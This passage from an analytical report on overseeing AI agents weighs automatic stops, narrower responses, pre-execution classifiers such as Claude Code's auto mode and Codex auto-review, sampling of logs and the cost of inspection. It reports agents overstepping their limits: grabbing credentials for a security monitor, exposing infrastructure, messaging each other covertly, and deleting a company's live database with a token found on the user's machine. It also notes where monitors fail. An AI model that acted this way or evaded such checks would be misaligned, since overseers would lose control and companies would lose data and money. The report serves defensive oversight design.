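| Total reaches 13.82 | 54% | £9,250 | £930 | Yes |

The company should therefore wait for the higher threshold before stopping the agent, although this takes about 24 seconds longer under a real fault.

The result depends heavily on whether the company can get its money back. If it could recall every wrong payment for £5 each, H would fall to about £860, and the alert would need a 70% chance of being real, so neither threshold would justify an automatic stop. If the payments were unrecoverable instant transfers of £4,800, H would be £828,000, and a 0.24% chance would be enough for both thresholds to justify one. A company should probably spend more effort on estimating H than on refining p, since H can vary by a factor of several hundred between kinds of payment.

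The rule does not account for deliberate false alarms. A fraudster or an angry supplier could halt all of the company's payments by sending five invoices with new bank details. This is a reason to make the automatic response as narrow as the evidence allows.

### Responses short of a shutdown

A milder response costs less when the alert is false, so weaker evidence can justify it. At the lower threshold, the alert has a 1.1% chance of being real and the break-even cost is about £200. Holding only the payments to changed accounts might well cost less than that, since the checker flags 1% of payments in normal operation.

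| Response | Alert that could justify it | Effect on the payables agent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | A weak sign with no clear cause, such as an unusual pace | 2 payments a minute instead of 20 |
| Remove one permission | Evidence about one kind of action | No payments to accounts changed this month |
| Hold new actions for approval | An unclear alert about actions that are hard to reverse | Payments wait for a person |
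| Suspend | Strong evidence of a fault, such as the higher threshold or a payment to a forbidden account | No new actions, but the agent's work is saved |
| Shut down and revoke everything | Signs that the agent is evading control, such as using somebody else's credentials or creating an administrator account | The agent and its sub-agents end, and staff search for what they left behind |

Slowing the agent gives a person more time to respond. At a tenth of its normal speed, the agent makes about 17 wrong payments in 35 minutes instead of 175. The monitor also gathers evidence ten times more slowly, so moving from the lower threshold to the higher one takes about four minutes instead of 24 seconds. This delay does no extra harm, because the agent makes about two wrong payments in either case.

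Holding payments for approval works only if somebody is there to approve them. If 20 arrive every minute, a single reviewer would soon fall far behind or start approving them without looking. Holding only the few payments that a check has flagged is more practical.

Existing access systems can carry out some of these narrower responses. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to deny access to particular sessions without affecting the role that issued them. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define messages for changes in somebody's role and for changes in risk level between low, medium and high, so a bank could reduce an agent's access without ending it. Both companies would first have to agree what each level means.

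### If the monitor fails, or nobody answers

When the monitor stops working, the company can let the agent continue unwatched or stop it until the monitor works again. With one fault every 30 days, the chance that a fault begins during a particular ten-minute outage is about 1 in 4,300. By the break-even rule, stopping all payments during every brief outage would therefore cost much more than it saved. The company could instead slow ordinary payments, hold payments to new accounts, and suspend the agent if the outage lasts.

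This calculation assumes that the outage is unrelated to the agent. An agent that can reach the monitor may have caused the outage, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool in July. If an agent has that ability, the loss of the monitor should count as a serious alert and lead to the agent's suspension.

OpenAI plans to terminate evaluations automatically if the staff it pages do not answer "within a short period of time", as a backstop to its half-hour targets. It did not say how long that period would be.

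An unanswered page increases the harm expected while the company waits, though it doesn't make the alert more likely to be real. If nobody will look at the payables agent for another eight hours, H rises to £240,000, and a 0.8% chance that the alert is real is enough to justify a stop. Even alerts raised at the lower threshold meet that requirement. With a five-minute limit on answering the page, the agent would make about 32 wrong payments before the program stopped it, compared with more than 2,400 if it continued until the morning.

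Acknowledging an alert should not permanently cancel the timer for stopping the agent. The staff who received OpenAI's alert on 27 June answered it, so a system that stops the agent only when nobody responds would have let that run continue. A safer design gives the person who acknowledges the alert a fixed amount of extra time, then stops the agent unless they have recorded a decision.

Anthropic's post of 31 August describes a classifier, used in its own cyber evaluations, that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before execution, automatically ends the task and alerts a person, who judges the attempt after the stop. The classifier can still fail if it doesn't recognise an attempt.

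Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to run a monitor that is given the limits of the exercise. If a run exceeds those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic built a similar classifier for higher-risk training, but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade monitoring. Automatic stops create this risk in training because a model that loses its reward whenever it is caught may learn to avoid being caught.

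Automatic stops are well suited to tests. If Anthropic wrongly ends an evaluation, it loses some computing time and can run the evaluation again, so C is small. A classifier that suits tests could be too sensitive for an agent in daily use, where wrongly stopping a company's payments, for example, would keep its suppliers waiting. A company would need to know the classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary work before copying the design.

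OpenAI plans tools that would let staff choose which evaluations to halt by workload, type of agent or type of test. This would help with cases like the version OpenAI missed until 29 July, provided its list of running work is complete.

### Half-finished payments

Even a correct stop can cause a wrong payment if it leaves a job half done. For example, if an agent is stopped after submitting a transfer but before marking the invoice as paid, the company's accounts still show the invoice as unpaid, and the restarted agent pays it again.

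SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, the documentation for a product that manages staff accounts, warns that long-running operations fail if somebody disables the product's identity partway through.

The simplest remedy is to stop between transactions. The gateway blocks new transfers but still lets the agent record the result of any the bank has already accepted. With a payment every three seconds, this adds very little delay. The agent should also give each invoice a fixed payment reference, so that the gateway or the bank can reject a second transfer with the same reference. If the alert suggests that the agent is tampering with the accounts, the company should cut off all of the agent's access immediately and compare its accounts with the bank's records afterwards.

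Some completed steps need a compensating action, which is a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as a recall request for a transfer or a correcting entry for a wrong entry in the accounts. A separate program with its own credentials has to carry these out, since the agent no longer has access. It should generally work backwards from the latest step. For example, it should cancel any queued payments that depend on the supplier's new bank details before it restores the old ones.

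Automatic compensation can also do harm. In the 90 seconds before the automatic stop, the agent makes 30 payments, of which about 8 are wrong. Recalling all 30 would take back about 22 good payments and annoy many suppliers. If the recall deadline is short, the program could request recalls for the flagged payments immediately and leave the rest for a person to check.

Some effects of an agent's actions remain after it is stopped, until somebody looks for them. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents created public entry points to its cloud systems that potentially exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. Stopping the agents would not have closed those entry points. The company needs a record of everything the agent has created or changed, and the gateway's events can also be used for this.

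### Who may restart the agent

A program that can stop an agent automatically should not also restart it automatically. If the fault remains, the agent will do more harm until the next alert, and the cycle may repeat all night. The agent and its sub-agents should not be able to use the restart control.

For the payables agent, two people could decide together whether to restart it. Someone from accounts can judge whether the payments were right, and someone from security can check that no copied credentials, queued payments or new accounts remain. Neither should be under pressure to finish that day's payment run. They should issue new credentials and restart the agent at a reduced speed, so that a mistaken restart does less damage while they respond.

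OpenAI plans to define who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration. After the July incident, it required a separate decision before each workload could resume, with restrictions on the workload's environment and network access. It did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber evaluations. Anthropic resumed most of its training but kept some high-risk training environments paused until people could review them.

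Human reviewers can still wrongly dismiss an alert. In earlier checks of its training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could be similarly strict about restarting an agent by requiring the reviewer to first write down what caused the alert and what has changed since, rather than accepting that it was probably a false alarm.

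## What can streaming oversight not do, and which other checks are needed?

Stopping an agent prevents only its later actions. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, in a single action. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

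### One request to delete a database

Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that a deletion was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway one request to delete a storage volume. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume at once, with no way to undo it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, also complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

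The fastest alert in the earlier time budget, from a rule that needs only one event, took up to nine seconds, so it would have arrived as the deletion finished. A one-second alert would have been no better, because Railway already had the request and nobody could withdraw it. A monitor might have done more by pausing the agent when it picked up a token that nobody had given it for the task, but only if the pause took effect before the agent's next request.

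Railway had restored PocketOS's data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. PocketOS was lucky, since Railway's normal process offered no way to reverse the deletion.

### Limiting what one action can do

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse the same deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, which had no such delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. This safeguard is called *recoverable deletion*, in which the system hides the data immediately but destroys it only later.

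If deletion is recoverable, even a daily review could save the data. In the payment example, the daily review took at most 25 hours to report a fault and people took another 35 minutes to respond, which leaves about 22 hours to spare. A fast alert would still be useful because customers would have an outage until somebody restored the database. The agent also must not have permission to empty the trash, or it could destroy the data early.

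A *delayed commit* holds a change back until somebody confirms it. Railway's dashboard, for example, can collect changes into a list that a person reviews before any take effect. The delay helps only if the agent can't confirm its own list. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, uses a related design in which the software rolls back a command if the approver blocks it. Rollback works for files in a sealed environment, but it can't recall an email or an instant payment.

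Spending limits cap the loss from one action. A limit of £5,000 per payment would stop payment of a fraudulent £480,000 invoice. A narrowly scoped credential is the equivalent for data. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but this token covered the user's whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

A company can also remove the dangerous command altogether. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that version 8 of Prisma's database software has no reset command. Prisma is selling a product here, but an agent clearly can't misuse a command that doesn't exist. (It could still send the database an equivalent instruction directly, if its credentials allow that.)

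Recoverable deletion, spending limits, narrow credentials and the removal of dangerous commands work without anyone judging beforehand whether an action is right. When a company can't keep an action small or make it reversible, it needs to check whether the action is right before allowing it.

### How well does Claude Code's auto mode judge?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands. In *auto mode*, a language model classifier makes that decision instead, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. The classifier checks everything else in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks the action, and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second reasons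 through the case and can overrule it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading it to a bad decision, and keeps out hostile text from web pages and files. However, it also means the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up or made up the name of the item it is trying to delete.

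Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error counted | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions, beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

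Even at a wrongful-block rate of 0.4% per action, a run of 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. That is tolerable because a block doesn't end the run. The agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer, and Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

The 17% is more worrying, and quite uncertain. It is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those.

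In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Most of these errors arise in the second stage, since the first misses far fewer. For a few irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, a company might therefore do better with the stricter first stage and a person's approval. If agents rarely need to delete databases, an 8.5% rate of needless questions would cause very few interruptions.

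### Is a person better?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared auto mode with human approval. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

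Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, so having a tired person review what the classifier allowed would have helped very little. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A database administrator who gets one request a week would probably be far more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

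Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, with a language model grading the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but the users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Attacks designed to fool the classifier are a harder test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

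BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand summary of a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions (115 of 142), a much worse result than Anthropic's 17%. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the stress test deliberately placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not allowed to change. If the 81% figure holds up, the miss rate may depend mainly on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

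These error rates now affect many people because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and no network. A second agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected 7. Codex found another way in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

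The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. It also approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, but this measures convenience more than accuracy. If users approve nearly everything, as they do in Claude Code, a reviewer can match their approvals by approving nearly everything too.

OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the recorded runs from the Hugging Face attack. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging because a program could end a run after a single flag. But auto-review normally rejects only the flagged action and lets the agent continue. These agents were extremely persistent, and we can't tell from the recordings what they would have tried after a rejection.

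The published finding also omits the number of runs, the exact detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is especially important in a hacking test, where many permitted actions look dangerous. It is also unclear which actions would have reached the reviewer. According to OpenAI's documentation, auto-review does not run on actions the sandbox already allows. The agents had permission to use the package server, and they could set up their first message board using the shared credentials they had been given, without exploiting a security flaw. A reviewer that checks only actions crossing the sandbox boundary could therefore have missed the messages completely.

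Letting a model act again in the same environment tests safeguards better than replaying its recorded actions, because the model can react to being blocked. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI did this in environments where a model had previously misbehaved, and that its revised safeguards caught far more of the misbehaviour. The set of environments was small, and OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong in them.

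Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review does not guarantee security and is not meant to catch a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make each request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox.

### Harm that builds up slowly or across many agents

Some harm never produces an event that a pre-execution check would block or a live monitor would flag. Suppose the payables agent overpays one invoice in a hundred by £2 because it misreads a discount. Each payment is within the normal tolerance, but at 20 payments a minute the company loses £576 a day, or about £17,000 a month. A faster monitor wouldn't help, because the evidence arrives only when suppliers send their monthly statements. The natural check is to compare those statements with the payments each month.

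Harm can also be spread over many agents. Suppose one provider runs agents for 500 companies, and each company's agent makes a single payment to the same new account. The checker flags each payment once, which adds 3.22 to that agent's CUSUM total. This is below the threshold of 9.21, so no agent triggers an alert. A nightly query that groups payments by account instead of by agent would put this account at the top of the list. A streaming monitor could do the same grouping, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

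The hardest failures to catch are those nobody has anticipated. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a live monitor that used fixed rules to detect when a coding agent was in trouble. The agent failed 152 of 300 tasks, and the monitor raised no alert in 35 of those failures. In these cases, the agent had repaired the wrong part of the program, repaired it badly or stopped halfway, but no rule applied because its sequence of actions looked normal.

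### Asking old logs a new question

Stored logs let a company search for behaviour it did not know about when the agent was running. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past runs for the kinds of behaviour it had just learned about. Before the attack, hardly anyone would have asked whether agents were leaving each other notes in a package server's folder names, but once someone has seen one example, a language model can look for others.

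The search found trends that no single agent run could have shown. During one training run for the model behind most of the attack, the agents probed their surroundings increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. A dashboard that counted every unauthorised message equally would not have shown that rise.

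OpenAI also compared the logs with the results of the hacking test. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. This suggests that impossible tasks caused much of the misbehaviour and that removing them could reduce it. A live monitor could hardly have found this, because it takes many failed attempts to show that a task is impossible.

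Old logs can also include runs that nobody monitored. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run with tools.

The review that found the Medicare breach kept finding new cases. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). One agent had used login details it found online to get Census Bureau information, according to *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* (Hindustan Times). The information was public, and OpenAI said none of these incidents was a breach.

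Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, used data from the open web to identify a further incident, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Huamani and Burke report that OpenAI was still reviewing Transluce's findings, so a developer's own logs may not be the only useful record, and someone may look for an incident in other records before the developer looks for it in its logs.

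Publishing incidents helps other companies decide what to search for, as OpenAI's disclosure in July did for Anthropic. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour, together with six reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

A targeted search finds more of the problems the company already suspects, but it can't show how many unsuspected problems remain. To estimate that, the company needs a random sample.

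### What does a clean sample prove?

Suppose a company picks 3,000 runs at random from those its monitor did not flag. Reviewers read them all and find no incident. If a share q of the unflagged runs contained an incident, the chance of finding none in n runs would be:

**(1 − q)ⁿ**

The 95% upper bound on q is the largest q that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample. For a large sample of n runs, it is close to 3/n, so 3,000 clean runs give a bound of about 0.1%.

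Some papers use a two-sided interval, which gives a slightly higher limit. *CertClaim* (2026), a study of ways to verify which model a coding service uses, puts the limit at 8.4% after no false alarms in 42 tests. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a limit of 0.038% after none in 10,000.

A sample can put a bound of 0.1% on the share of unflagged runs that contain an incident, but the monitor may still miss most incidents. If the company has a million unflagged runs, up to 1,000 of them could contain an incident. If the monitor caught 50 incidents in the same period, it may have missed none or as many as 95% of the total.

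Finding rare incidents also takes very large samples. Anthropic's review found six harmful runs in 141,006. A random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. It makes sense to sample more heavily from runs where an incident would be serious, such as those with access to payments, as long as the company calculates a separate bound for each group.

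The 0.1% bound holds only if the reviewer recognises every incident in the sample. If the reviewer catches half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. A company can estimate the share that reviewers catch by secretly adding runs with known incidents to the sample. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted incidents, they catch about 80%, and the bound becomes 0.125%. Planted incidents may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the true share could be lower and the bound higher.

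The reviewer should differ from the monitor, or it will probably miss the same incidents and report that the sample contains none. The logs must also contain evidence of those incidents.

The 3/n rule also requires the runs to be reasonably independent. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile content succeeded in auto mode. The rule would give an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and if repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the limit for new scenarios is closer to 4%.

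Finding one incident in the 3,000 would raise the bound only to about 0.16%. It would also give the company a real example of what its monitor misses, which may be more useful than the bound.

### What does constant inspection cost?

The amount of computing that streaming oversight needs depends heavily on how often a model reads the agent's work. Wang and colleagues compared checking every 15 steps with checking every 3 steps, on tasks the agent had either solved or failed without a monitor.

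| Tasks, by result without a monitor | Tokens per task, check every 15 steps | Tokens per task, check every 3 steps | Effect of more frequent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.30 million | 0.45 million | Little benefit: at least 88% solved at every interval tested |
| Failed | 0.49 million | 0.70 million | Share solved rose from 14% to 24% |

The extra checks helped only on tasks that were going wrong, and a company doesn't know in advance which those are. *Cadence* therefore checks less often while a run goes well and returns to frequent checks after a serious mistake. This saves money on coding tasks, where an undetected mistake usually wastes effort. It would be risky for an agent with payment access, because a sudden fault after a long quiet period would occur when checks are furthest apart.

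Searching old logs can also be expensive. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack, not counting the researchers' time.

Human attention is often scarcer than computing power. If a person needs half an hour to read a run, 3,000 runs take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year. A language model can read the runs first, but people then have to check how many incidents it misses.

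Inspection also exposes private data, because the most useful logs contain users' requests, file contents and sometimes passwords. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions used only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. This protects other users, but the results may not apply to them. Any random sample drawn only from volunteers has the same limitation.

Keeping logs for longer helps companies find older incidents, but each extra month of logs also gives an intruder more to steal. If Anthropic and OpenAI had deleted their logs after 30 days, their searches would have missed Anthropic's April incident and the Medicare breach. A reasonable compromise is to keep the structured record of each action (time, tool, account, result) for a year or more, and to delete or encrypt the full text sooner. The company would then be less able to search old reasoning, which was the most revealing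 part of OpenAI's logs.

### Which check suits which action?

The choice depends on how quickly the harm occurs, whether anyone can undo it, and whether one event is enough to recognise it.

| Kind of action | Speed of harm | Can it be undone? | Visible in one event? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database or its backups | Seconds | Only with delayed deletion | Yes | Narrow credentials, delayed deletion and a person's approval |
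| A large transfer to a new account | Seconds | Rarely | Partly: the amount and new account, but not the fraud | Payment limit and a call to the supplier |
| Many small payments | Minutes | Often, before a deadline | Usually not | Streaming alert with an automatic stop, and an hourly cap |
| Connecting to a forbidden system | Seconds to hours | Not once data has leaked | Yes | Block at the gateway, then suspend the agent |
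| Editing code under version control | Hours to days | Yes, until the code goes live | Rarely | Review of the finished work before release |
| Small overpayments or favouring one supplier | Weeks | Mostly | No | Monthly comparison with outside records |
| One odd step by each of many agents | Hours to weeks | Varies | No | Nightly query across all agents |
| Behaviour nobody has thought of | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Random samples and new searches of old logs |

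Most agents need several of these checks because the same credentials allow different kinds of action. The payables agent can make one large transfer, make hundreds of small wrong ones, or overpay slightly for months.

No alert prompts the work in the last row, so the company has to schedule it. The company could set aside a few days each month to review a random sample, and search its old logs whenever another developer publishes a report of an incident.
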